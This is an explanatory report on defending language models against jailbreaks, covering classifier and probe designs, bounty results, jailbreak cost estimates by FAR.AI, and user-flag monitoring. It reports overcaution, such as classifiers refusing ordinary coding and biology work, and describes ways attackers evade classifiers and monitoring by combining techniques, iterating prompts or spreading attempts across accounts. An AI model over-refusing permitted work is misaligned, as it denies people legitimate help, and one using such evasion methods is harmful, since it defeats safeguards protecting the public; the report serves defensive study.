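Anthropic's further testing exposed a weakness in the first design. The output classifier judged each answer without seeing the question, and some answers look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This used 50% more computing than the first system, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

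They first added a classifier that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it only refers cases and does not refuse them.

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the protected model computes internally as it writes. If ψ is the list of those numbers, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

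*p* = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*),

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute ψ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Averaging its score over 16 tokens during training keeps a single odd word from triggering it. The probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

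| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

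The reduction in computing is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the final system's rate of serious weaknesses is based on a single discovery. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Attackers' skill and rewards also varied between rounds.

How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the first generation had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

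Universal jailbreaks remain possible. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some that worked against the version with two classifiers in sequence. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports a 100% success rate across the leading models his team tested, although the attacks had become much harder.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that evaded the first generation of classifiers, and to 49% under another. But *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so developers cannot count on it.

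### What stronger filters cost users

A reported jailbreak can quickly lead to more over-refusal, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards in June. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

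Anthropic says this jailbreak gave attackers little, because several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the restriction hindered ordinary programmers but did little to stop attackers, who could use other models. Anthropic says it blocks such borderline requests so that a jailbreak has to get through a margin of mostly harmless content before it reaches anything dangerous.

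Developers can sometimes reduce over-refusal by defining more carefully what to block. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still does not. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no before-and-after figures for jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the change weakened security.

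### Refusing to write attacks

A developer can also make its models less useful as attackers by training them to refuse to write jailbreak prompts. The evidence that this works is indirect. When participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment asked ChatGPT outright for a jailbreak prompt, it refused, and refusals also disrupted many of Rahman and colleagues' automated attacks.

These refusals slow attackers down but do not stop them for long. Some of Yu and colleagues' participants found ways around them, and Kritz and colleagues jailbroke the attacker models first. Attackers can also retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

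Refusals also hinder people who test models for legitimate reasons. *AI Security Leaderboard* used open-weight models to rate how harmful its test requests were, because commercial models often refused. It used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the requests. The problem mainly affects outside researchers, because large developers can use their own models without refusal training, as Anthropic did to generate data for its classifiers.

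Outside researchers face other obstacles. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for its handling of safeguards that restricted work on frontier language models, and promised to make the safeguards visible to users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. About a month before their article appeared, Anthropic had announced a programme for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

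In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) extend the objection to computer security in general. Most people who ask about security are developers, students and defenders, and an attacker whose request fails can switch models. In September 2026, their company, Scale AI, sent 1,849 human-written misuse prompts to six models. The most compliant, an open-weight model, gave usable offensive help on 44% of them.

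This is a good argument against refusing routine questions, but it is weaker for tasks that only the most advanced closed models can do, because refusal can still deny attackers those abilities until open-weight models catch up. Oathout and colleagues do not recommend dropping refusals either. They write four versions of each topic and check whether a model becomes more cautious as the risk increases, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

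### Spotting an attacker by the number of attempts

Automated attacks usually need many tries, which makes them easy to notice. PAIR may send 90 variants of one request, and Yu and colleagues' program may send 100. Anthropic has proposed watching for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. It also lists retrospective analysis of misuse among Fable 5's defences, but has not said how many attackers this analysis catches.

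Counting each user's flags can separate attackers from harmless users even when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, and the developer investigates anyone with three flags in a day. If errors were independent, a person sending 100 harmless messages a day would reach three flags about once in 50,000 days. An attacker who sent 100 variants of a forbidden request in a day would get about 90 flags if the classifier caught 90% of them.

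Strong classifiers and account monitoring reinforce each other, because a classifier that is hard to beat forces an attacker to make more attempts, which gives monitoring more activity to detect. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration each sent almost 900 messages on average.

In practice, errors are not independent. A toxicologist may trigger the same classifier all day, and authorised testers behave like attackers. Sharma and colleagues counted bounty participants as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, so the rule in the example could have flagged all of them. Developers would need a way to exempt approved testers, and testers without approval would still face suspicion.

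An attacker can also keep the number of attempts on any one account low by using several accounts or by developing the attack on another model. Wang and colleagues found that attacks recorded against one model often worked on others. Monitoring is therefore likely to catch careless attackers more often than well-prepared ones.

### The price of a jailbreak in July 2026

The research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. Its testers broke known jailbreaks into 67 techniques and assembled 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced red teamer chose another 500.

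The test requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination was first tried on eight requests per area. Combinations that succeeded on at least half were then tried on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tried on the full set of 72. *AI Security Leaderboard* calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the full set in one or more areas.

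| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It treats ten slight variations on one trick as ten discoveries, so FAR.AI also made a more careful estimate:

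cost ≈ *c* × [*k* + *s*(*K* − *k*)] × *n* × *r*.

Here *c* is the price of one query, *k* is the number of queries in a quick first test, *s* is the share of combinations that pass it, and *K* is the number of queries needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. The attacker tries *n* combinations on average before one works, and *r* corrects for near-duplicates. FAR.AI set *k* at 8 and *K* at 103. If *c* is $0.02, *s* is 5%, *n* is 100, and *r* is 2, each combination takes 12.75 queries on average, and the expected cost is $51.

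By this method, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $102 to $206 per area and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $307 to $581, excluding biology, where neither had a universal jailbreak. The ranking stays the same, but Gemini no longer costs less than $300. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also overstates the result when it says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every area.

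The $14,200 is a statistical minimum, not a price anyone paid. Finding no successes among a limited number of combinations shows only that successes are rare, so FAR.AI calculated what an attacker would probably have to spend if successes were as common as the data allow. The minimum may be too high because it is the same whether or not the attacker uses the quick first test, which cut the estimated cost for the two weaker models by a factor of roughly 5 to 11.

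The automatic judges probably missed some universal jailbreaks on the weaker models. Checked against human labels, they counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because people who checked 200 random replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, found no successful jailbreaks.

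A more important limit is that FAR.AI left out every attack that revises its prompts in response to the target's replies. That excludes PAIR, TAP and most other automated attackers researchers have built since 2023. FAR.AI acknowledges that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models. The results therefore show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist combinations of known tricks, but not that they would resist a persistent automated attacker.

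FAR.AI attributes the gap between the models to more than a year of work on layered defences, including Anthropic's classifiers and similar safeguards at OpenAI. The test cannot confirm this because it measured each system as a whole, but the explanation is consistent with the large effect that classifiers had in Sharma and colleagues' comparison.

Later tests also found large differences between models. In Scale AI's September test, the two best closed models gave usable offensive help on fewer than 1% of prompts, and the other closed models did so on fewer than 16%. In a ranking of 31 models by the security company F5, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came fourth for capability and 24th for security.
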